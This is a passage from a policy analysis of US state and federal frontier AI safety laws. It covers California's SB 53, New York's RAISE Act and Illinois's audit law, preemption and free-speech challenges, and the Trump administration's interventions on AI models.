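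That argument supports a federal law but not necessarily preemption, since a federal regulator could work alongside state regulators. The argument also depends on how seriously the federal regulator takes its job. Bullock himself notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the minimum level of state protection into "a federal ceiling." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The FRONTIER Act nearly meets that test on audits, incident reports and emergency powers, but it fails on whistleblowers if its preemption clause displaces any of California's protections for them.

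### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

Anthropic has long said it would prefer a federal safety law, but it has supported state laws while Congress has not passed one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the proposed moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times* in June 2025. When the company endorsed SB 53 that September, it said federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted.

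Amodei set out his own plan for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, giving people time to find problems before AI sped up research further. Amodei opposes a general pause.

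His plan goes well beyond SB 53, which requires neither outside testing nor a delay. It overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders could stop a training run, but the waiting period would apply even without a finding of imminent danger. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He objects that large companies can use regulation to burden smaller rivals. A waiting period would mostly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, but it could also protect their lead if it slowed close competitors.

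OpenAI supported preemption earlier, proposing in March 2025 that the White House give AI companies relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. More recently, it has supported a stronger SB 53 and independent verification. This brings it closer to Anthropic on what the rules should contain, but it may still prefer a single national set.

### Federal action without a statute

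The administration's approach to AI safety changed after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026. In early June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine models before release. The National Security Agency leads the evaluation of the models' offensive cyber capabilities, according to Bullock. The framework does not require companies to publish anything.

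On 12 June the administration went much further and used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. No state official could have done this under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Bullock criticizes the decision as improvised because the government used powers that Congress had not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

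Trump's public position shifted several times in the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," under national intelligence director Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

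The FTC also reportedly opened an AI inquiry. The agency can demand documents from companies and sue over unfair or deceptive practices, so the inquiry could lead to a case similar to California's suit against OpenAI. The inquiry would not require developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents on a continuing basis.

On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These positions are compatible if the government manages risks through voluntary testing and individual interventions instead of general rules. The mandatory audits in the FRONTIER Act are harder to reconcile with his statement, so it is uncertain whether Trump would sign such a bill to obtain preemption.

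Federal officials have now acted on frontier AI safety by testing models and, in one case, forcing a company to withdraw one. But no federal law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, or report a loss of control. A company that declines the voluntary tests has no general federal duty to explain how it manages catastrophic risk, while SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to do so.

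## Whether the laws would survive in court

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have asked a court to strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, June 2026) discusses both laws and mentions no suit against either. Companies and trade groups have challenged similar state laws, and those cases suggest which arguments would be most likely to succeed. The table ranks those arguments from strongest to weakest.

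| Argument | Duty most at risk | Reason for its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech: the state makes developers express opinions about risk | The framework and the summaries of risk assessments | A federal appeals court has blocked comparable duties in other industries |
| Interstate commerce: the state regulates business elsewhere | Duties for models that a company trains and uses outside the state | The Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of this argument in 2023 |
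| Vagueness and trade secrets | Transparency reports | Both laws list what a report must contain and allow redactions |
| Preemption by the December 2025 executive order | Any duty | The order is not the kind of law that overrides a state statute |

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, preemption would become the strongest argument against every state duty that the act's preemption clause covers.

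### Preemption without an act of Congress

A challenger relying on the executive order would start from the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The president has called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones," as DWT quotes the order. The challenger would then argue that California's framework duty is invalid because it adds a burden and so conflicts with federal policy.

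The argument that a president's policy overrides state law fails because a federal policy is not necessarily federal law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and laws made under the Constitution. A president's order has the same force only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president power over the matter. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because the president could not create a binding domestic rule on his own.

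The administration has a better precedent in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which concerned another California disclosure law, one that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries. The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 similarly interferes with the president's policy on AI and national security. But in *Medellín* the Court described the settlement of claims with foreign countries as a narrow, long-established presidential power, and a general preference for light regulation is much further from that power.

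A federal agency can override state law by rule only if Congress has given it authority over the subject. The Federal Communications Commission, which the order asked to consider a disclosure standard for AI, regulates communication by wire and radio, and a laboratory's safety framework is neither. The commission has already lost a similar case over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favor some traffic over other traffic. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the commission's blanket ban on state net neutrality laws because the commission lacked the authority to impose it. A policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, which the order also requested, would be weaker still because it would only explain how the agency reads existing law.

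Congress clearly has the power to preempt both state laws, because developing and selling frontier models is interstate commerce. But a federal law that preempts them must regulate private parties or give them rights. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply order state legislatures not to pass a law. A bare moratorium on state AI laws could be challenged on that ground, although Congress could probably avoid the problem by giving developers a federal right to be free of state rules. The FRONTIER Act is safer from this challenge because it puts federal duties on developers.

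### Clauses that yield to federal law

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, according to the text from the California Legislature. This clause adds little, because the Constitution already makes federal law override conflicting state law. SB 53 also has a severability clause, so that if judges strike down parts of the law, the valid parts remain in force. According to the text from the New York Legislature, the RAISE Act has a severability clause but no preemption clause, though the result should be the same in both states.

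California's exception for federal contracts could matter more. If a Pentagon contract barred a developer from revealing certain test results, the developer would not have to summarize them in its transparency report. Federal agencies might also use contract terms to free a company from other duties under SB 53 without action by Congress, but only where the contract and the law "strictly" conflict. New York has no such exception, so a developer there would have to redact the results on national security grounds or argue that the state was unconstitutionally obstructing federal operations.

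Both states can also accept federal incident reporting instead of their own, in three steps:

1. The state agency adopts a regulation approving a federal law, rule or guidance document. The federal standard must be meant to address catastrophic risk, and be substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rules or stricter.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
3. From then on, meeting the federal standard satisfies the state duty, and failing to meet it violates state law.

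Because the states can approve federal guidance, they could fine a large developer for ignoring guidance that is otherwise voluntary. The agency must withdraw its approval if the federal standard no longer qualifies. The June 2026 draft in Congress would probably not have qualified in New York, because it set a deadline of 15 days and the state's is 72 hours.

### Rules that follow a model across state lines

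Under the dormant Commerce Clause, states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. Courts infer this limit from Congress's power over interstate commerce. A company that trains its models in Texas could use the doctrine to challenge SB 53's requirement that it follow its safety framework wherever it works. The company could argue that it builds one model for the whole country and cannot realistically run a separate safety process for California. The requirement would then let California control what the company does in Texas, which the company would say is beyond a state's power.

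The Supreme Court rejected the last step of a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or lose those customers. The producers conceded that the ban did not favor California farmers, but argued that a state law may not have the practical effect of controlling commerce beyond the state's borders. All nine justices refused to adopt that as a general rule.

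The decision left in place an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats everyone equally is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on that point by 5 votes to 4, and the majority disagreed about why.

SB 53 would probably pass the *Pike* test. Writing a framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and the state has a serious interest in learning about risks to its residents. The law also burdens companies with headquarters in California most heavily, rather than protecting them from out-of-state competitors.

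SB 53 is more vulnerable where a developer has no connection to California. The pork ban applied only to meat sold in the state, but SB 53 has no such limit. Suppose a large company trains a model in Texas, uses it only there and has no customers in California. Read literally, SB 53 requires the company to send Cal OES a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for that internal use. The *Ross* decision left open challenges to laws that directly regulate dealings entirely outside a state. A court would probably avoid the problem by reading SB 53 to cover only developers with some link to California.

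New York's law requires a link to the state, but its academic exemption favors the state's own universities. A Michigan university whose frontier model ran in New York could have duties that Columbia would not. Courts rarely uphold laws that openly discriminate against out-of-state interests, and the Supreme Court applied that principle to a nonprofit in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997). A university that won such a case would probably gain the same exemption or cause New York's universities to lose theirs, and neither result would help OpenAI or Google.

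Recent rulings on other state laws also favor the states. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law* reports that a judge dismissed the preemption and out-of-state regulation claims against California's climate disclosure laws early but let the free speech claim continue. Law360's *Colo. Exits Pharma Group's Challenge Of Drug Discount Law* reports that a federal court rejected a drug industry group's claims that a Colorado law on discounted drugs conflicted with federal law and controlled business outside the state.

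### When a state may compel speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, including speech by companies. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that courts apply to compelled disclosures.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass. |
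| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass. |

The easiest test for the laws to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure because a business has little First Amendment interest in withholding plain facts about the terms of its services.

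The Court limited that principle in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centers' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic."

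Two 2024 decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, involved laws closer to SB 53. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar content. The court held that this would make companies express views on controversial political topics. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked those requirements, but suggested that a state could make a platform disclose the content policies it already had.

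The other decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned a law that made online businesses assess how their products might harm children and plan how to reduce the danger. The court again applied strict scrutiny, because businesses would have to "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful content.

### Whether a safety framework is fact or opinion

A developer could use these two decisions to challenge the framework duty. A state may usually make a company disclose facts about its products, but needs an exceptional reason to make it express opinions on disputed questions. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain which abilities could make a model catastrophically dangerous and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Experts disagree about both, so a court might treat the framework as a compelled opinion. It would then apply strict scrutiny, and California would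 probably lose.

California can reply that a framework mostly states facts about how a company runs its own business, such as which tests it uses, who approves a release and how it protects model weights. The state does not supply the wording or set the thresholds, and a company that considers catastrophe very unlikely can say so in its framework. The required disclosures are also further from censorship than those in *NetChoice*, where the state wanted businesses to judge other people's speech.

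This reply works partly because SB 53 requires so little. Companies are free to write vague frameworks, which makes it harder for them to claim that California is dictating what they say. If the state told developers exactly how to rate each risk, the frameworks would be more useful but the law would be harder to defend. New York has already moved slightly in that direction by requiring detail. An appeal there would go to the Second Circuit, which is not bound by the Ninth Circuit's decisions.

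The reply is weaker where scientists disagree about a danger, since the Ninth Circuit has not limited "controversial" topics to political ones. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weed killer, because the science was disputed. But the companies rejected the conclusions in those warnings about their products, while a developer reports its own conclusions under SB 53.

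A court could also uphold some of the requirements for a transparency report and reject others. The release date, the supported languages and a model's score on a biology test are plainly factual. A statement that the remaining risk is "acceptable" is a judgment, and a state would find it harder to defend a law requiring one.

The ban on misleading statements raises a different problem because it restricts what developers say instead of requiring them to speak. States may ban misleading advertising, but a chief executive's newspaper essay on whether AI threatens humanity looks more like political speech. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith helps California defend the ban, and a court could uphold it by applying it only to statements that promote a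 company or its products.

### xAI's suit over training data

The nearest test case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and whether any of it is synthetic. xAI sued over the law at the end of December 2025. In the same week, it published a safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires, and it did not challenge SB 53.

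On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, and he found no sign in the statute that California was trying to influence the models' output. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning at length. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals."

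California's victory was narrow. Bernal used intermediate scrutiny instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once the parties had gathered more evidence, for example about whether the summaries were of much use to customers.

Bernal also doubted xAI's claim that AB 2013 was too vague to follow, because the law's list of topics shows developers what to include. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have similar lists. A developer could still argue that a particular term, such as "substantially modified," is unclear when applied to one of its models.

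xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on 18 November, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. It points out that the Ninth Circuit has already applied *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising, in a 2019 case about warnings on cell phone radiation. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also favors a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

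A ruling for California would help SB 53 only somewhat, because a list of data sources is more factual than a risk assessment. A ruling for xAI would matter more, because if the state cannot easily require a company to say what data it used, it will have even more trouble requiring the company to explain how it judges catastrophic risk.

The climate disclosure case shows why this distinction could matter. California's SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, while SB 261 requires them to report their financial risks from climate change. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). The court gave no reasons, but at a hearing in January 2026 the judges asked where to draw the line between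 standardized data and a narrative that depends on judgment, as FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* reports. A frontier AI framework is much closer to such a narrative.

### Whether confidential reports are safer

Incident reports are easier to defend in court than frameworks, mainly because they describe events. Explaining why an incident must be reported can require some judgment about whether catastrophic risk has increased, but the report is clearly not a political statement.

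The Ninth Circuit has also been more lenient toward some laws that require companies to report to the government. In 2025 it upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to give a state agency information about their prices. According to PhRMA (2026), the industry group that lost, the court applied intermediate scrutiny to any such requirement to report about specific products. A requirement to report incidents involving a particular model could qualify.

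The Supreme Court may reconsider that ruling. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* lists the level of scrutiny as one of the two issues in PhRMA's petition. On 22 June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views, which they do for only about a dozen petitions a term (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). The Trump administration has told officials to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel disclosure, and the request gives it a chance to influence the test for such laws.

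The other issue in PhRMA is whether Oregon takes companies' property by publishing their trade secrets when it considers disclosure to be in the public interest. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are less vulnerable to that claim, because both laws let developers redact trade secrets and both keep incident reports confidential.

Confidentiality alone does not protect a reporting duty, however. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to assessments of risks to children even though they were confidential. That is a problem for the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the states, which also contain judgments about danger. California could argue that SB 53 requires only a summary of "any assessment" the company has already made, while the children's law forced businesses to write new ones. The framework duty weakens that distinction because it also covers internal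 risks.

### Who could sue, and what would remain

The companies best placed to make the free speech argument have little reason to make it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, and a company that dislikes the law can comply by publishing a vague framework, which costs much less than a lawsuit. The Justice Department has more reason to sue, but it is unclear whether it could do so to protect companies' speech. Its own claims would rest mainly on preemption and interstate commerce, which are weaker grounds than free speech. A challenge becomes more likely if a state fines a developer or if New York's DFS demands much more detail.

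If a court struck down only the duty to publish a framework, the laws' severability clauses should preserve incident reporting in both states and whistleblower protection in California. A court might also let the states require a company to write and follow a framework without publishing it. But neither law requires developers to send the framework to a regulator, so until New York made a rule requiring that, officials would have no routine way to know what a company had promised.

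## Whether federalism keeps safety oversight alive

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have outlasted every attempt to displace them so far, and their supporters draw a larger conclusion from that. Under federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states, the states can regulate a dangerous technology if Washington does not. Applied to frontier AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

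1. Congress has left a gap, because no federal statute makes developers manage catastrophic risk.
2. A few states can fill that gap for the whole country, because the developers are based there or sell there.
3. The states' rules change what developers do, as well as what they publish.
4. Washington cannot easily remove those rules.
5. American AI development therefore stays under safety oversight even when federal policy is deregulatory.

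Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024), a commentary from the time of SB 1047, required only that a California law improve on the absence of a federal one. SB 53 meets that standard. The conclusion above rests on a higher standard because people who hear that AI is "under safety oversight" will assume that somebody is checking on the developers and can step in.

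### The gap in Washington

Congress has left a gap, but the federal government is more active than it was when Newsom signed SB 53. According to CSIS, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which powerful models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe," but the order Trump signed in June made the process voluntary.

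The federal government has also shown that it can be much tougher than any state. In April, Anthropic chose to keep its Mythos model from the public, and CSIS writes that no authority could have compelled it to do so. In June, however, the administration forced the company to withdraw Fable 5. Such interventions do not replace standing rules, which only the states have supplied so far.

### How one state's rule becomes a national one

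California's rules reach the rest of the country mainly because so many AI companies are based in the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there, and in 2024 Brookings counted 32 of Forbes' top 50 AI companies in California. SB 53 regulates the company, so the company's framework applies to a model wherever the company trains it and whoever uses it.

New York relies on its market instead, since its law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. A developer could avoid such a law by leaving the state, but that would be expensive. For example, if a company earned $20 billion a year from American customers and its sales followed population, leaving Illinois, which has a little under 4 percent of the US population, would cost it more than $700 million a year. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims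 to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois together have about 20 percent of the population and, by their lawmakers' estimate, about 40 percent of the US AI market.

Companies would also find it hard to vary how carefully they train a frontier model by state. They can show an age warning only to users in Utah, because they know roughly where their users are, but Californians and Texans use the same trained model. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* compares SB 53 to California's consumer privacy law and predicts that companies will follow one set of safety practices everywhere. Scholars call this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust, which carmakers often met nationwide instead of building two versions.

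State laws have their strongest national effect through published documents and through safety practices that a company adopts across its business. Anyone in Ohio can read a framework that California law requires a company to publish. But incident reports are confidential, so Ohio's officials would learn of one only if California chose to tell them. After the Hugging Face attack, officials from 15 states had to ask OpenAI for its records themselves. California's whistleblower protections also may not help an engineer who works in Texas.

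State laws also spread when other legislatures copy them. CSIS attributes much of the similarity between frontier AI laws to a small group of companies, experts and advocacy groups that worked on several of them at once. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a lead writer of California's expert report and helped run a working group on the European Union's code of practice.

### Illinois and its audit requirement

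Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dougherty reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as built on the same template as the first two.

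The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents as the California and New York laws. It therefore repeats the gap that probably let the Hugging Face attack go unreported. Like New York's law, it sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, charges large frontier developers for the cost of oversight, and makes them register and name their major owners.

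The main addition is a yearly outside audit, which no other state requires. It works as follows:

1. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result.
2. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It can make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and forbid note-taking.
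3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses whether the staff responsible for safety have real authority.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

An audit would have helped with the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, since an auditor could have looked at the company's records to see whether it had assessed loss of control. The auditor checks compliance with the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of internal risk, but not with the separate duty to report incidents. State officials have a right only to the redacted report, so the auditor may know more than they do.

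TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is weak because the audit checks compliance, not whether a model is safe. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, told Dougherty that this limited scope is also the law's weakness, because a company could pass its audit and still release a risky model.

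Illinois also lets safety staff report dangers directly to the agency that oversees its law, which California's whistleblower rules do not allow when the danger involves no violation of law. The Illinois law bars the state's cities from regulating frontier models, much as some members of Congress want to bar states from doing so. A federal standard could replace the state's own only if it also required independent audits. The current voluntary federal testing would not qualify.

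### Bills in Massachusetts and Michigan

Two other bills show how strongly California's version now influences legislatures.

| Law or bill | Status | Developers with the main duties | Outside audits | Usual deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | None | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | None | 72 hours |
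| Illinois SB 315 | Registration from 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | Yearly | 72 hours |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Not yet passed in mid-2026 | Same as California | None | 15 days |
| Michigan HB 4668 | In a House committee in March 2026 | More than $5 million of compute for one model and $100 million for all models in a year | Required | The developer decides whether and how to report |

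The Michigan bill matters politically because its sponsor, Sarah Lightner, is a Republican. She introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) on 24 June 2025, a week before the US Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. It would require safety protocols, risk assessments and audits, and would protect whistleblowers. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported that it had support from both parties. A committee approved it without changes that September, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025), but LegiList's *HB 4668* still listed it in committee six months later.

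The Mackinac Center (2025), a free-market think tank in Michigan, warned that Lightner's proposals would drive AI development out of the state, probably to China or elsewhere in Asia. But a frontier developer would gain little by leaving Michigan if it still sold its models in New York and Illinois. The warning is more relevant to smaller companies, because Michigan's spending test has no minimum revenue.

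In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the California, New York and Michigan bills and saw their differences as a sign that the debate over AI governance was still unsettled. The laws passed since then are much more alike. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect," in which the New York and Massachusetts texts quickly moved toward California's law once California had passed one that the industry could accept. States can still add to the template, as Illinois did, but Illinois had the two leading developers' support and gave companies until 2028 to prepare.

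### Whether the duties change conduct

This is the weakest premise. Much of SB 53 turns existing company practices into law, as Brookings acknowledges. It may still keep companies from abandoning those practices, but that effect is hard to observe, since it would consist of companies not doing something they might otherwise have done.

The visible changes in SB 53's first eleven months mostly involved documents. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a framework to comply with the law, but neither appears to have said publicly that it delayed or changed a release because of it. The law did not keep Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, or make OpenAI contain its agents securely. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, so the accident and the investigations that followed are a better explanation for that change than SB 53, which had already been in force for six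 months.

SB 53 holds a developer only to its own promises, so Brookings goes too far when it describes the catastrophic risk standard as a "duty of care" that courts can evaluate.

Supporters can fairly reply that eleven months is a short trial, and that legal duties often work through routines that outsiders never see. For example, a safety team may win an argument about testing because the company's lawyers fear making a false statement. The first good evidence may come from the Illinois audits, which will record each year whether companies did what they had promised.

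### What Washington can remove

Congress is a greater threat to the state laws than the president is. The December 2025 executive order has not suspended any of them. Congress could preempt them, but most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a minority of senators can usually block preemption. In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, Senator Wiener said "it keeps coming back," comparing the repeated attempts at preemption to *Night of the Living Dead*.

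The gridlock that has kept Congress from passing a frontier AI statute also protects the state laws passed in its absence. If Congress could agree, it could set federal rules and preempt the state laws in the same bill, as the main House proposals would. Oversight would survive if the federal rules were at least as strong and the federal government enforced them, but federalism would not stop Congress from replacing the state laws with weaker ones.

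A weak state law could become the national ceiling if other states copied the version industry accepts, Congress modeled a federal law on it, and a preemption clause then stopped any state from going further. Parts of this have already happened. CSIS found that the June 2026 House draft has the same core elements as the state laws, which CSIS treats as a possible blueprint for Congress. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel."

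So far, the federal texts have gone well beyond the state laws they copied. The danger is that negotiators might remove provisions before a final vote, as lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany did. If negotiators cut the federal audits but kept the preemption clause, Illinois would lose a protection it already has in law.

A state law can also block a stronger federal one. In 2022 Congress considered a national privacy law, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Members from California, including House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, worried that it would protect Californians less than their state's law, although Brookings cites analyses that found the federal bill stronger overall. Their resistance helped delay the bill until the session ended, leaving people in states without privacy laws without the protections it would have given them. California's representatives could face a similar choice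 over a federal AI law that was better for most of the country but displaced SB 53.

Federal officials can also pressure state legislators without changing any law. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia campaigned on his defiance and won his race for the state Senate in June. Other Republicans may still prefer to avoid a fight with the White House, which could leave frontier AI law mostly to Democratic states.

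### Rules from states where people cannot vote

Critics of state regulation usually object first to the burden of conflicting rules. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* counts more than 1,000 AI bills across the country and argues that a patchwork would handicap American companies against China. For frontier safety laws, however, the added burden is small, even with Illinois as a third state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers that programs built for California and New York will need "only modest adjustments" for most of the Illinois law. A company can meet all three states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

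A real conflict would arise if one state required what another prohibited. For example, one might make developers publish the full results of testing their models for biological weapons risks, while another banned publication as too dangerous. None of the three laws creates that problem. However, Brookings warned in 2024 that Texas and Florida were writing technology rules from a conservative point of view. If those states began to regulate how companies train models, developers could face contradictory demands.

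Thierer's better objection is that Sacramento and Albany "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," and it becomes stronger as the state laws become more similar. *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, by Frazier and Thierer, similarly accuses a few large states of imposing their will on everyone else. Texans cannot vote in California's elections, yet California's rules affect the models they use and the companies they invest in. Supporters cannot reply that the laws affect only Californians, because their own argument depends on the laws affecting people elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three states have created "essentially a national framework."

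*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues on constitutional grounds that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. It also argues that congressional inaction does not give states authority to fill the gap. But states already have the authority to protect their residents, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes a general ban on state laws with out-of-state effects unlikely.

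The democratic objection still has some force, though more against some duties than others. A Texan loses very little when a San Francisco company has to publish a safety framework, and gains some information. The objection would be much more serious if California could ban the release of a model that Texans wanted. By choosing light duties, the states have therefore made their national influence easier to defend but less useful. Congress can also replace the rules whenever a House majority, enough senators to end a filibuster, and the president agree on something better.

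### What a state cannot do

States lack several of the powers that matter most for addressing the worst AI risks. Brookings points out that California cannot restrict exports of AI chips or change visa rules, and has little ability to pursue international agreements or influence military use of AI.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model from a San Francisco laboratory, California's attorney general could fine the laboratory for breaking any of the security promises in its framework. The state could not trace the thieves through classified intelligence, impose sanctions on the government that sent them, or negotiate to keep the model from spreading. It might not even learn of the theft, because the laboratory has to report it only if someone is hurt.

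The states would also struggle to judge some of the risks their laws cover. An evaluator may need classified knowledge of how biological weapons work to decide whether a model gives expert-level help with one. No state agency has a right to the results of the National Security Agency's tests of models' hacking abilities.

The state laws cover almost no military use. All three define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from lawful federal activity. If the Pentagon lawfully used a frontier model to choose targets, and the model contributed to a disaster, these laws would not have required the developer to assess that risk in advance.

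State law can do little about developers abroad either. New York's Act may cover a Chinese open-weight model once someone runs it in the state, but the attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no US offices or assets.

These limits are a good reason to want a federal regulator as well. They do not weaken the case for state oversight of problems inside a company, such as failing to run a promised test or punishing an employee for speaking up, because state officials can investigate those without an intelligence agency.

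### Dependence on a few legislatures

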